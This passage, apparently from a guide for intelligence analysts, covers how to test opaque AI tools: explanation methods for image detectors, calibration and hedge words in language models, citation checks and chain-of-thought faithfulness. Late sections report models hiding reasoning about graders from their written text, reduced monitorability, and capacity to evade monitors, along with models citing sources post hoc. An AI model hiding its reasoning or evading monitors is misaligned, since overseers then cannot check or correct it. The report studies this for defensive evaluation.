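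Researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to changed conditions. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on new, unlabelled images, using the model's own guesses as labels. In tests on small standard images, this recovered part of the lost coverage but produced longer lists of possible labels. Their theoretical limits hold only if the change stays within a stated size. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) instead sets an upper limit on the lost coverage based on how far the distribution of scores has moved. Both methods allow for change but require an assumption about its size. If an adversary is actively working on his camouflage, the analyst can justify that assumption only with newly checked cases.

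## Explanation methods for a model the analyst cannot open

Checked cases show how often a tool is wrong but not why, and knowing why can help an analyst anticipate errors that aren't yet in her log. Suppose the contractor trained the launcher detector mostly on desert images. A loaded launcher leaves deep tracks in sand, so nearly every launcher in those images stood at the end of a pair of tracks, and the model learned to respond to the tracks more than to the vehicle. It would do very well in tests on other desert images, which also contain tracks, but it would miss launchers on paved roads and flag any heavy lorry in the desert. Researchers call a cue like these tracks a *shortcut* or a *spurious cue*.

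Explanation methods are meant to identify which parts of an input produced an output. Several of them need only inputs and outputs, so they work on a model that only the company can open. However, the tool has to accept altered images and return a score for each one. If a platform only draws boxes on incoming imagery, the analyst has to ask the contractor or a test unit to run the method for her.

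### Masking

In masking, the user covers one part of the image at a time, runs the tool again and notes how far the score falls. Suppose the detector gives a desert tile a score of 0.90. The score falls to 0.84 with the vehicle covered, 0.25 with the tracks covered, and 0.05 with both covered. The tool still reports a launcher when no vehicle is visible, which exposes its shortcut of relying mainly on the tracks.

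Masking can also miss the shortcut. Software usually slides a small square across the image, but tracks are long and thin, so each square hides only a fragment of them. The visible remainder keeps the score up, and the heat map may be almost blank. Some cues, such as haze or sensor noise, have no specific location to cover. The square itself may also lower the score, because the model was not trained on images of deserts with a grey patch in the middle.

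Masking one part at a time also fails when either of two cues is enough to produce a high score. Suppose a second detector scores the same tile 0.90, but 0.87 with the vehicle covered, 0.86 with the tracks covered and 0.05 with both covered. Covering one part lowers the score by only 0.03 or 0.04, which wrongly suggests that neither part matters.

An analyst can design a better test, but only if she already suspects that the tool is responding to the tracks. She covers their full length with sand copied from nearby, and then pastes tracks into empty desert tiles to see whether the tool raises an alarm.

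### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many parts at once. The software divides the tile into patches, makes several hundred copies with a random selection of patches hidden in each, and runs them all through the tool. Copies that resemble the original count for more. It then fits a simple formula to the scores:

score ≈ c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and each a is that patch's estimated importance. CREST's *AI and System Developers*, a guide from a British research centre on security threats, warns that such a model may not hold for other cases. It also says that people are very good at inventing a reason for any combination of features they are shown.

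SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are parts of the image and the payoff is the score. For part i of an image with n parts, the value is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are visible. The formula averages what part i adds over every order in which someone could uncover the parts. If the tracks appear first, they raise the first detector's score from 0.05 to 0.84. If they appear after the vehicle, they raise it from 0.25 to 0.90. The tracks' value is the average of these two gains, 0.79 and 0.65, which is 0.72. The vehicle's value is 0.13, and the two values add up to 0.85, the full difference in score between the covered and the uncovered tile. With 20 parts there are more than a million combinations,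 so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample.

The table compares the methods on both detectors. The LIME results use assumed weights of 1 for the intact tile, 0.5 for a tile with one part hidden, and 0.1 for a tile with both parts hidden.

| | First detector: vehicle | First detector: tracks | Second detector: vehicle | Second detector: tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one part | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
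| LIME | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

All three methods expose the first detector. On the second they give very different numbers, although every calculation is correct, because each measures something different using the same four scores. None of these numbers directly shows whether tracks alone would set off an alarm. To find that out, the analyst has to look at the score with only the vehicle covered, which is 0.87.

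### Counterfactuals, similar cases and saliency maps

A *counterfactual* is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The first detector's box disappears if someone brushes out the tracks, but stays if someone replaces the vehicle with bare sand. CREST's guide recommends such "what-if" questions because users can test a model with them without retraining it. But one case can have several valid counterfactuals. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that methods differ in what they count as a minimal change. Turning the vehicle by 90 degrees might also remove the box, and a contractor who did not want to discuss the tracks could show the customer that counterfactual instead.

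Another method displays the labelled images that most resemble the new tile. If the ten closest matches all show launchers at the end of tracks, the analyst may spot the pattern herself. This method requires a library of past cases and a program that measures similarity. If that program is separate from the detector, it may match images on colour or terrain that did not affect the detector's score.

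A gradient saliency map shows how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and computing it requires access to the model's internals. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the simplest case, a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the gradient is the two weights. For a neural network, software computes the gradient by working backwards through all the layers, which is much faster than running the model on hundreds of masked copies of the image. An analyst without the weights has to accept the contractor's map unchecked. The map looks much like a masking map on screen, so the display should name the method.

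### A real case from radar imagery

The sand tracks are invented, but something similar turned up in MSTAR, a standard military dataset. Sandia National Laboratory collected its radar images of ten types of vehicle in the 1990s. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background, then computed each region's Shapley value for eight models with test accuracies between 93 and 98%.

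The background accounted for 27 to 50% of the total, and in four of the eight models it outweighed the vehicle. The most accurate model, at 98.2%, relied on the background most. All the scenes were flat grassland, but the brightness and texture of the ground differed slightly between vehicle types, in both the training and test images. When the researchers evened out the brightness, the background's share fell, although the larger models still picked up its texture.

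Li and colleagues replaced each hidden region with random noise unlike any of the three regions, and a different filling would probably change the exact percentages. But earlier studies that they cite had shown that models could identify the vehicle type better than chance from pieces of background that contained no vehicle. A user who had only the accuracy figures would have chosen the model most likely to fail on different terrain.

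### Whether the methods find what drove the output

An explanation method can also be wrong, and its errors are harder to notice because nobody has a record of what actually produced the model's output. Researchers therefore build test cases in which they know what produced it.

The first of the 2018 sanity checks replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers. This erases what the model learned, so an explanation of its output should change completely. The second check trains the model on images with shuffled labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the saliency methods in the original study fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods drew nearly the same map for the model trained on shuffled labels as for the properly trained one. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a method whose map still had the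 outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had become random. These maps traced the edges in the picture, which viewers would find convincing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reran the checks on composite images built so that the researchers knew which object determined the label. Two methods that work quite differently both passed. The paper argues that the original tasks mixed up the effects of a bad method with those of a badly chosen test, but it accepts that a map independent of the model explains nothing. An analyst can't randomise the weights of a closed tool, but a buyer can require the contractor to do it and report the result. Methods based on masking are less likely to produce a map that doesn't depend on the model, because they use the model's own scores.

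A harder test is whether a method reveals a shortcut that nobody has pointed out. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to one class of training images. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched its answer more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They compared the maps from four gradient methods with the ideal map, which highlights only the cue. On their similarity scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

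For hand X-rays with a tag, the flawed model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, but the normal model's maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though that model did not use the tag. For dogs the ranges overlapped, at 0.71 to 0.88 for the flawed model and 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal one. These methods tend to highlight a conspicuous object whether or not the model uses it. A map that highlights the tracks is therefore weak evidence against a detector, and the analyst should check whether the detector relies on them by removing them from the image. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background. When people judged the models using three kinds of explanation, they rejected a flawed model with only one kind, and only after being warned about the cue.

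Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, so their numbers don't apply directly to a closed tool. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

The newest results are better, at least on planted cues. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests models that read an image and a text together, so it is relevant to tools that fuse imagery with reports. A planted mark raised the image's share of the attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%, and a planted line naming a site raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. The method flagged every case with the image shortcut and 73.8% of those with the text shortcut, with no false alarms. The groups started with only 10 or 15 inputs each, so this is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The method works without advance knowledge of the cue, because it looks for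 cases that differ from a reference set. It would not detect reliance on the sand tracks if the reference set came from the same desert, since that reliance would then look normal.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) hides whole concepts instead of patches and treats the model as a black box. Its developers trained a series of classifiers with a coloured block in a growing share of the training images, from none to all. As the classifiers came to depend on the block, the importance the method assigned to real concepts fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. The developers were testing their own method, and they found a trend across many classifiers, whereas an analyst has one detector and no clean version to compare it with.

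*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for shortcuts across a whole dataset instead of image by image. It divides every image into the same blocks, ranks them by importance and tests whether the ranking differs between models by more than chance. This suits cues with a fixed position, such as a hospital tag that is always in the same corner. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) argues that adding up attributions in this way assumes the cue is in the same place in every image. That assumption may not hold for vehicle tracks, which can approach from any direction.

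### When methods disagree

Two explanation methods will often give different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means unrelated orders. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark in which many popular methods estimated importance no better than random. It also cites a study of chest X-rays in which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists.

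Much of this disagreement comes from how the methods work or are set up, as with the second detector in the table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore advises users to check, before drawing any conclusion, that both methods explain the same score, divide the input in the same way, treat hidden parts alike and use enough samples. *GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreement to how methods hide features and handle combinations of them. In the example, the gap between masking and Shapley values suggested that either cue was enough on its own. *XALIGN* (2026) also treats disagreement as information, but adds that data scientists lack good ways to work out what it means, a task that would be even harder for an analyst on shift.

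Explanations can also differ because the underlying models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models that made the same predictions and found different attributions. A contractor's update can therefore change which cues a detector uses without changing any of its answers on the test set.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

If explanations are this unreliable, an agency might do better to measure a tool's errors carefully and not try to explain its outputs. Linda Weissgold, who headed analysis at the CIA, thinks this would never satisfy the people who read intelligence. She once briefed President George W. Bush and, according to Breaking Defense, said she couldn't imagine telling a president that "the black box just told me so". She was talking about generative AI, but the objection applies to any opaque tool.

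Explaining why a tool produced a result lets other people contribute what they know. If the analyst says that the tool reacted to tracks, a colleague may remember that fuel tankers crossed the area the day before. An error rate gives the colleague no such detail to check. It also describes past cases, whereas the customer is asking about this one.

But current methods often can't supply the tool's true reason, and a plausible false one does more harm than an honest statement such as "about 65% of such detections have been right". Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, cite a remark by Peter Norvig of Google that it is ironic to demand explanations from computers when humans can be so poor at giving them. The analyst can also have her own reasons for a judgement. If the tool draws her attention to a vehicle and she then counts its axles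 and recognises the missile canister, she can defend her judgement without knowing why the tool flagged it. Weissgold herself approves of AI that finds overlooked documents or alerts analysts to events, where a person still examines the material.

People who think accuracy is enough often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Trials had shown what it did and for whom, and withholding it until someone understood the mechanism would have helped nobody. By the same reasoning, analysts should use a tool that has passed a fair test on representative cases, and rely on it in proportion to its results. CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* describes a model of human decision-making that produced a rule of this kind: with no other source to consult, accept the AI's recommendation only when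 its confidence exceeds 94%. The rule requires a calibrated tool, and the detector in the garrison log was not calibrated.

The comparison with medicine fails because it depends on "representative cases", and intelligence tests may not stay representative. Diseases can evolve resistance, but an adversary can learn about a test and deliberately change what the tool is shown, for example by sweeping away tracks or laying them behind a decoy. Intelligence tests also lack the outcome data of a good trial. The radar models scored up to 98% on their test while relying on the ground. Accuracy is enough where conditions are stable and somebody checks the outputs, as when a tool sorts images that an analyst will open anyway. When a unit moves the tool to new terrain, past accuracy is not enough, and even an imperfect explanation may show what to test first.

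Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 paper that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to read, rather than black boxes with explanations added. She reasons that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because it would then be equal to the model and nobody would need the black box. She also argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data has meaningful features, such as a person's age or record.

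A readable model for detecting missile launchers might give three points for a missile canister, three for four or more axles, two for the right length and one for tracks, and raise an alarm at six points. An analyst can see that tracks alone would never trigger the alarm, and can object if the axle rule seems wrong. But something has to count the axles, and if a neural network does that, the count is still opaque. Some image models are partly readable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents one designed to show the role of each image patch, and its maps of those roles changed as they should when the researchers randomised the model's weights. The user can see where such a model found its evidence, but not what it recognised there. Contractors also have a commercial reason to avoid readable models, since anyone who sees the scoring rules can copy them.

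Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for tools that rank reports, sites or people from a list of recorded features. Before buying an opaque model for such work, an agency should ask the contractor to show that an interpretable one performs worse. For detection in imagery, the agency will usually have to accept an opaque model, test it on the terrain it will cover, and require a person to interpret the image independently before a detection becomes a judgement.

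### What the analyst, the customer and the reviewer each need

Knowing who is asking for the explanation settles part of the dispute. CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis* treats explanation as a process in which two parties come to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. It distinguishes three levels of relevance. A *cluster* is a group of features that usually occur together, such as tracks and launchers. A *belief* gives a reason for the cluster, such as that heavy vehicles sink into sand. A *policy* justifies the belief and ties it to an action, such as sending a drone to look.

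Baber and colleagues, who developed the framework at the University of Birmingham, point out that methods like LIME show the features but not the beliefs behind them, so the user can't question the reasoning. The tool works on correlations, which people easily mistake for causes. Baber and colleagues also want the person who receives an explanation to be able to challenge it, by disputing the features or asking what would happen if one were absent. The framework separates needs that a single heat map can't meet, but it is a way of thinking about the problem and does not show that explanations built on it lead to better analysis.

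The analyst needs to know whether the cue behind a detection is reliable in her area. Masking and what-if tests help her judge this, because she can vary the input and knows what tracks mean in that terrain, but she rarely has time for them during an operation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concludes that in fast-moving military settings, decisions will depend mainly on what the display shows at the time, including the tool's confidence and limits. Explanations will mostly help users understand the tool better for next time.

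The analyst's customer, a commander or a minister, has little use for Shapley values. He needs to know why she believes a launcher is there, how likely that is, how much of the case rests on the tool and what would change her mind. In CREST's terms, he needs the belief and the policy. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, thought the matter unsettled enough to commission CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which studies how to communicate intelligence that draws on such tools to decision-makers.

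A reviewer, such as an inspector or a court, has to reconstruct events afterwards. Preece, Braines and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, list system examiners as a separate kind of recipient of explanations, alongside a system's operators and the people who use its outputs to make decisions. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* warns that users can be certain of an output but rarely of how the system reached it, which makes the process hard to defend under scrutiny. It holds the managers of the process accountable, not the tool's users or developers.

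The reviewer therefore depends more on records than on explanation methods. The unit has to keep the image as the model received it, the score, the threshold, the model version and a note of what the analyst saw and concluded. If the contractor has since replaced the model and kept no copy, nobody can run a masking test on the version that drew the box.

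## Laboratory tests of language models used for analysis

A launcher detector returns a box and a score, and the analyst can mark the box right or wrong. A paragraph from a language model may contain five correct claims and one wrong one, and the model may express confidence as a word, as a percentage or not at all. The analyst can still keep a log and compare it with the truth, but she first has to decide what counts as an error and what counts as stated confidence.

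### How a model answers a question over a set of reports

Suppose an analyst asks, "Where is the 4th Missile Battalion?" and her tool searches 8,000 reports. (The battalion and reports are invented.) That is too much text to give the model at once, so most tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program first picks a few passages for the model to work from.

The search program turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then takes, say, the five passages closest to the question. A report that refers to the battalion only by its commander's name may come sixth, in which case the analyst won't know that it exists.

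The software then combines the five passages, the question and the contractor's standing instructions into a single text, called the prompt. If a passage is too long, the software may cut it, and the cut may remove a warning that the source is doubtful. Few products show the user the full prompt.

Next, the model writes an answer, choosing each word or part of a word from the likely continuations. It draws on the passages and on its training, and the finished sentence looks the same either way. The choice of words is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. An Air Force intelligence unit raises this problem in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The unit adds that a model may invent its sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way.

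Finally, the tool attaches citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes the Command R+ system, in which the model predicts which documents are relevant, then which to cite, writes an answer without citations and then writes one with them. But a citation does not show that the document influenced the sentence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a model can answer from what it learned in training and add a reference that fits the answer.

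### Stated percentages and actual accuracy

The simplest check is to ask the model how sure it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this method because it works on closed models, whose developers often withhold the models' internal probabilities. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a confidence percentage with every answer. They graded the results with the Brier score, on which lower is better. A person who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

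Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did worst at 0.367, so an analyst needs to know exactly which version her tool runs. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also tested a human volunteer, who scored 0.105, but only one, with one minute per question.

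*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. In the terms of Directive 203, that is the difference between "very likely" and "likely". The models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, which matters for intelligence analysts because the questions that reach them are seldom easy. The models were underconfident on easy questions about science or a short reading passage.

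One of the six sets is closer to forecasting. The models received a person's sex and minimum age, estimated the age at death, and gave the probability that the estimate would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from US life tables. On the hardest version, the models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Across all versions, the five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. So some models can state sound probabilities when good statistics exist and were probably in their training data, but no comparable statistics exist for military subjects such as missile battalions.

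Asking a model to grade an existing answer works less well. In another of the six sets, Michael and colleagues gave the models answers, about half of them deliberately false, and had them rate whether each was correct. The models were again overconfident. An analyst who pastes in a summary and asks "Is this right?" should give little weight to a yes.

### What a model means by "likely"

ODNI's directive lets analysts choose between two sets of seven terms. One set includes "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", and the other includes "improbable", "probable" and "highly probable". Neither set includes "possible", although the word is very common in ordinary prose. On NATO's scale, "likely" covers 60 to 90%, compared with 55 to 80% on ODNI's. Language models learned these words from text by people who mostly followed no scale.

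Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked models to put numbers on 17 expressions of uncertainty and compared the results with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4 differed from the people on 12 of them. Its median for "likely" was 15 points away from theirs, but its medians for "almost certain" and "about even" matched. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points when Tang and colleagues put the questions in Chinese. This should worry anyone who uses one model to translate hedged reports and another to summarise them.

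Newer models do better. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 words expresses, repeating each question ten times, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most other words somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. A reader who sees "unlikely" in a model's summary may therefore assume a lower probability than the model would attach to the word.

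Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a fitting word, and in a separate query asked what number that word stood for. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano and 27.0 for Mistral-7B. The last two did worse than if they had answered 50 every time. The directive's widest bands span 25 points, so the words these two small models choose carry almost no usable information. Even a 4.5-point error can move an estimate of 78% into the "very likely" band.

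A unit could learn from experience how reliable a particular model is when it uses a given hedge, much as it could use the earlier log to better interpret a detector's 0.9. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a method for doing this. They first compiled the numerical values people assign to 115 expressions and used them to interpret the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. These values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. Their method then replaces the human values with ones fitted to how often the model was right when it used each expression.

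However, the fitted values may not hold for other subjects. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) examined 13 models on 11 sets of questions. It compared each hedge with how consistently the model answered when asked the same question repeatedly, not with whether the answer was correct. For GPT-5, values learned on one set were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on other sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. A table of hedge meanings based on naval reporting might therefore be wrong for reporting on missile units.

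An analyst is safer asking the model for a percentage, correcting it against a log of past answers on similar questions, and choosing the directive's term herself. The percentage will probably be too high, but she can see the number she is correcting.

### Why ten agreeing answers can rest on one false report

Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals. The analyst asks the same question several times, in a new session each time, and compares the answers. In the version that Liu and Cohan use, a second model looks for contradictions sentence by sentence:

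agreement = 1 − (number of repeat answers that contradict the sentence ÷ number of repeat answers)

Comparing the answers sentence by sentence is useful because the location may stay the same in every answer while the date changes. The check works only if the tool generates a new answer each time. Some products store earlier answers or remove randomness, in which case the analyst learns nothing from perfect agreement.

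Low agreement is a good reason to distrust a claim, but high agreement is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Suppose that three of the five retrieved passages place the battalion at a river crossing. The first is an informant's report, the second is an allied service's account of the same informant, and the third is a daily summary that repeats the first. All three depend on one informant, who made the story up.

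The analyst asks ten times and gets "at the river crossing" ten times, sometimes citing A and sometimes B and C. Agreement is 100%. Suppose she knows that such claims from this informant have been right 60% of the time, and that before reading anything she thought the crossing as likely as not. If the ten answers were ten independent witnesses of that quality, the odds would be:

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, or about 98%

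But there is only one witness, so the probability is still 60%. She would write "almost certain" where the evidence supports "likely", and in this case even "likely" is wrong. The repeated answers measure how consistently the model reads the five passages, and they do so imprecisely, since a model that contradicts itself a quarter of the time would still give ten matching answers in about one trial out of 18.

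She can test what the answer depends on by removing report A and asking again, as she might mask part of an image. Here the answer won't change, because B and C remain. She has to remove everything that goes back to the informant, which she can identify only from the sourcing details in the reports. If the summary doesn't say where its information came from, neither she nor the model can trace it from the text.

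Rephrasing the question catches different errors. An analyst who asks "Why has the battalion moved?" assumes that it has, and a model may simply supply a reason. Asking "What suggests that the battalion is still in its garrison?" seeks the opposite evidence and may also bring up other reports, because the search program looks for passages close to the question's wording. If the two questions produce conflicting answers, the analyst should compare the lists of retrieved passages. Different lists suggest that the conflict came from the search step, while identical lists suggest that it came from the model.

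Whether these checks work better than asking the model how sure it is depends on the task. Duan and colleagues found that on science questions, GPT-4o's own hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than a leading sampling method did. Over a wider range of questions, the hedges did worse than the strongest alternatives.

### Checking claims against their citations

Sampling can't show whether a cited report supports an answer, so someone has to divide the answer into single claims, open each source and record whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. "The battalion reached the crossing on Tuesday with nine launchers" makes three claims (the place, the day and the number of launchers), and a report may support only two. A second model can do an initial check, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

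A citation can pass this check and still mislead. Suppose the model learned from an old news article that the battalion is based in a certain town. It writes that the battalion is there now and cites a recent report that mentions the town in passing. Researchers call this *post-rationalisation*, because the model produces the answer first and then finds a source for it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* tested whether Command R+ would cite documents that contained the right words only by accident, and concluded that the behaviour is probably common.

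Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the model they came from, and one was slightly worse. This is unsurprising, since the reward depended on the answer and not on how the agent reached it. Khan and Bhuyan used free cloud hardware, which can't run the largest models. They also tested on Wikipedia, where a model can recall a great deal from its training data. It has less to recall about secret reports that were never in that data, so the rate may be lower for them.

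A post-rationalised citation breaks Directive 203's rule on identifying sources even when the statement is true. If the agency later withdraws a report as a fabrication, analysts will look for the judgments that cite it and miss any that relied on it without citing it.

Checking every claim also does not reveal what the answer left out. As with the missed launchers, the analyst has to go through the reports for a few questions herself and count the relevant ones that the tool never retrieved.

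### Whether the written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before or alongside the answer. It reads like an analyst's notes: two reports agree, the image is old, so the battalion has probably moved. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that such assessments sound authoritative and analysts may give them too much weight.

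Researchers usually test a model's stated reasoning by adding a hint to a question. In a typical set-up, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly had an effect, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models mention such hints less than 20% of the time.

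*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes how people interpret these results. A chain of thought may leave out the hint and still contain steps that the model used. It may also mention the hint in a final check even if the hint didn't affect the answer. This is a fair point about measurement, though the paper's tests use small models, but it doesn't help the analyst much. If her question included the line "the brigade commander thinks it's a launcher", she needs to know whether that line changed the answer, even if the model did use the other steps.

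Reasoning models seem more faithful than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found a substantial difference for three reasoning models, although the study used only one kind of hint. The paper also cites work showing that a model can appear faithful while leaving out key factors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning, checks whether they carry through to the answer, and reports that the role of the written steps depends on how hard the task is. A model may not need them at all on an easy question.

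Model developers have become more cautious in 2026 about the reasoning that models write out, mainly because they use it to watch for misbehaviour. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compared the model's written reasoning with its internal activity during training. In a small share of training episodes, the internal activity contained reasoning about how a grader would judge the output, and none of it appeared in the text. Anthropic concluded that reading the text may no longer be enough to detect misbehaviour.

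OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well an observer can detect what the model is doing from its chain of thought. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that these findings come largely from tests in which its staff told the model to evade the monitors, and that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks needing little reasoning. OpenAI also says it has seen no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

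These statements show that the companies with the best access to the models don't treat the models' written reasoning as a complete record, and an analyst has even less reason to. They don't show that the reasoning on her screen is false, because her ordinary question about a battalion is not an adversarial test and nobody has told the model to hide anything.

An analyst can use a model's printed reasoning as an argument. If the reasoning refers to an old image, she can open the image and check its age, and the point holds or fails regardless of what the model did internally. But she shouldn't tell a customer that the tool reached its answer for the reasons it printed. To test for an unmentioned influence, such as a commander's opinion, she can ask the question ten times with that opinion in the prompt and ten times without it.

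### What research on model internals can show

Anthropic could make this comparison because it can record the numbers that pass through its model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers have found ways to translate those numbers into words. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this for each piece of text the model writes. The method estimates how a change in a layer's numbers would affect the output, and uses the estimate to express the layer's content in words. A reader can then follow an idea from the layer where it first appears to the layer where it reaches the text, or see it disappear before then.

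They then trained a second program on these traces to recognise unfaithful reasoning. They report that it also works on other datasets and types of model, and that the traces help show where the reasoning goes wrong. In the battalion example, a trace might show that the town from the old news article appeared in the early layers before the model had written anything about the cited report, which a citation check could not reveal.

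The method requires the model's weights, a way to record its activity during each answer, and examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning to train a second program to tell them apart. A military user of a closed model normally has none of these, because she sends text to a server and gets back only text, often without the probabilities of the words. The developer could run the analysis for her, but might have to see her question and the classified reports. A unit with the right specialists could do the work itself if it ran an openly published model on its own computers, but it would have to give up the closed models. In either case, the second program would give only a probability that the reasoning was unfaithful, and somebody would have to measure that program's errors.

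### Tests on intelligence-style tasks

Most of the studies above use questions with one right answer, often multiple-choice. Public tests closer to an analyst's work come mainly from cyber threat intelligence, where security staff write reports on hackers and their methods.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested OpenAI, Google and Mistral models on 350 real threat reports. The models had to extract facts from the reports and supply information about known hacker groups. Their answers varied from run to run, and their confidence was poorly calibrated. Giving them worked examples or training them further on the task didn't solve these problems. The models are now old, so their scores are probably a poor guide to how current ones perform, but a unit can run the same tests of accuracy, consistency and calibration on any model.

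*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks closer to an analyst's daily work. The models had to decide which of 488 articles were relevant, follow up leads from 55 web addresses, and draft a report that named the likely attacker, stated a level of confidence and recommended action. Analysts judged the drafts on accuracy and usefulness, whereas many benchmarks count the words a draft shares with a reference answer. According to the review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), no model met the standard for operational use. The review contrasts this result with another study, in which GPT-4o beat human experts on structured questions about the same field. It also notes that the benchmark comes from one organisation, which has not fully published its experts' criteria.

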